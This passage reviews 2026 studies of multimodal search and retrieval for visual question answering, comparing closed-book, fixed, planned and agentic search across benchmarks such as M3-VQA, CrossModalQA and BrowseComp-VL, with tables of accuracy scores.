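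The agent's accuracy was 69.7% when it answered immediately, 56.0% after one image search and 41.1% after two text searches. The agent searched again mainly on questions that were hard for it, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the second search did harm.

### Questions that need several lookups

Questions that depend on several facts should favour a system that plans its searches. *M3-VQA* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,125 such questions, which on average need 3.1 steps and involve 2.8 entities. Some require a chain of lookups. For example, given a photograph of the Aveiro municipal stadium in Portugal, a system must say which country the stadium's sport comes from. It has to identify the stadium, find out that it is for football, and look up football's origins. Other questions require separate lookups followed by a comparison, such as finding where each of several cat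 breeds comes from and naming the most common country. Answers can be lists, and the score is the overlap between the model's list and the correct one.

The study compared two ways of searching 2 million Wikipedia entries. The fixed method uses the whole question as one text query and the whole photograph as one image query. In the planned method, GPT-4o splits the question into smaller ones, chooses the tools and reviews what they return. The model under test only writes the final answer.

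| Model | Closed-book | Fixed search | Planned search | Correct sentences supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 25.7% | 31.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.6% | 36.6% | 38.9% | 58.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 18.7% | 25.3% | 29.4% | 46.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 31.3% | 33.2% | 36.4% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 22.0% | 25.8% | 28.9% | 47.2% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 23.5% | 24.7% | 28.0% | 46.9% |
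| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | 20.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 42.3% |
| Average | 24.5% | 27.8% | 31.6% | 49.9% |

Planning helped every model, adding an average of 3.8 points to the 3.4 gained from fixed search. The combined gain was only 28% of what the correct sentences would have added, and planned search did worse than giving the models just the entities' names, with which they averaged 34.7%. Some of the benefit of planning may come from GPT-4o's own knowledge, because a planner that recognises the stadium can put its name in the next query. The test therefore measures the value of a good planner and shows little about whether the seven models could plan for themselves.

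Partial evidence still helped. On three-step chains, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 26.2% with no evidence, 35.3% with evidence for one step, 45.7% with evidence for two and 59.5% with evidence for all three. But Ma and colleagues chose the evidence sentences by hand and included no misleading text.

Real retrieval usually returns some wrong material too, and in one test it made the answers worse. *CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has 1,863 questions, asked without a photograph, that take an average of 3.5 steps through Wikipedia articles and pictures to answer. Some describe an entity by its appearance and ask for a fact about it, some lead through written facts to a picture and ask about a visible detail, and others require comparing several pictures. GPT-4o wrote all the answers below. Exact match here requires an answer to contain every fact in the reference answer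 and no others, while F1 gives partial credit.

| Material given to GPT-4o | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed-book) | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Articles and pictures from M²RAG | 14.2% | 27.5% |
| Results from mKG-RAG, searching pictures | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Results from mKG-RAG, searching text | 19.2% | 22.1% |
| Correct articles and pictures | 66.1% | 70.3% |

All three retrieval set-ups scored below closed-book GPT-4o. M²RAG's F1 was within 0.1 points of GPT-4o's, so its answers had about the same balance of right and wrong facts. However, fewer of its answers were both complete and free of errors. For 71% of questions, its first five results included something useful, but those results contained only 32% of the articles and pictures needed.

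Retrieval lowered scores most on questions whose answer was a visible detail. On questions that start from a description, pass through written facts and end at a picture, GPT-4o's exact-match score fell from 37.2% closed-book to 15.1% with M²RAG. The closed-book score may be so high because a colour or shape is easier to guess than a date. On questions that end in a written fact, M²RAG raised F1 from 20.9% to 28.2%.

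The comparison is somewhat unfair to mKG-RAG, because its usual retriever needs a photograph and Cai and colleagues could run only two text-query versions. None of these systems can choose not to search. On exact match, searching harmed more answers than it corrected for all three, so never searching beat always searching. A model that could choose when to search might have beaten both.

### Search agents in late 2026

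Recent search agents can usually run text searches and reverse image searches, search for pictures using words, and open web pages. Visual-Seeker, from June 2026, and ModalSearcher, from November, are both versions of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Work on both concentrated on making the agent look for new pictures partway through a task.

In one example from *Visual-Seeker* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the agent was given a photograph of a person wearing a necklace and asked which fruit the founder of the necklace's brand is eating on the poster of a 2018 documentary. The agent cropped the photograph, identified the brand as Vivienne Westwood, found the documentary by text search, and then searched for the poster. The answer was a banana.

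Zhang and colleagues trained Visual-Seeker on about 5,000 worked examples, most of them produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance depended heavily on the kinds of questions in those examples. On VisBrowse, a benchmark that requires finding images, the original model scored 15.4% with tools. Training on ordinary factual questions lowered this to 10.7%. Adding longer chains of facts raised it to 20.1%, and adding 800 questions whose answers were in an image on the web raised it to 34.7%. Without its text-to-image search tool, the finished agent scored 20.1%.

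*ModalSearcher* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on about 16,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning, again with a reward for right answers and correct format but no penalty for searching. On 200 questions that called for a new picture, the agent's rate of searching for pictures rose from 37.9% to 93.4% of questions, and the share of those searches that repeated an earlier one fell from 70.8% to 51.6%. The total number of searches fell on two benchmarks and rose on two others, so training didn't simply make the agent search more.

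Training gave ModalSearcher almost no new knowledge. Averaged over four benchmarks, it scored 49.4% with its tools and 14.4% without them, while the original model scored 27.7% with tools and 14.0% without. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depends on searching, so the agent would be little better than the original model if its search tools failed.

The next table shows the effect of tools on larger models too. Each cell gives accuracy without tools, then with them. BrowseComp-VL needs longer chains of searches than the other two benchmarks. The GPT-6 scores come from *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the others from Yin and colleagues. The two teams used different tools and probably different judges, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

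| Model | MMSearch | FVQA | BrowseComp-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.0% → 52.0% | 27.9% → 51.9% | 21.8% → 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.8% → 67.8% | 60.7% → 68.3% | 43.1% → 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% → 65.7% | 54.4% → 69.0% | 48.6% → 49.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49.1% → 64.9% | 52.9% → 68.8% | 38.6% → 51.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.3% → 74.3% | 60.7% → 74.7% | 46.1% → 63.9% |

ModalSearcher, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.3%, 69.9% and 48.1% with tools. It came within about 5 points of GPT-6 Astra on the first two benchmarks but was 16 points behind on BrowseComp-VL.

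Strong models still gained from tools on the six search benchmarks in OpenVLHarness. GPT-6 Astra averaged 47.6% without tools and 62.6% with them, a gain of 15.0 points, and Qwen3-VL-32B gained 18.1 points from a much lower starting score. The largest models gained little on the multiple-choice questions about food and culture. The difference is probably because the search benchmarks require facts that even GPT-6 Astra hasn't learned. Longer reasoning helped much less than tools. Raising the base model's reasoning effort from the second-highest setting to the highest multiplied its token use by 2.7 and added 0.7 points over 22 benchmarks.

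The gains in OpenVLHarness come from a set of nine tools, which includes text recognition, depth estimation and a code-writing agent as well as three search tools. Zhou and colleagues report each model's score with the complete set, but give no separate score for the search tools. Astra's gain ranged from 7.0 points on image questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, to 25.7 on MMSearch-Plus.

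On the hardest benchmarks, tools sometimes did not help. In the Visual-Seeker tests, GPT-5's score on MM-BrowseComp fell from 10.3% without tools to 9.4% with them. Visual-Seeker scored 16.1% on the same benchmark and used an average of 14.1 of its 15 permitted turns, compared with 4.3 turns on MMSearch. It may be running out of turns before it finds the answer.

These 2026 studies compare models without tools to models that choose among tools. None of them tests the same model with a search on every question, or counts how often searching fixes a wrong answer and how often it makes a right answer wrong. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-6 Astra does better by choosing when to search than it would by always searching.
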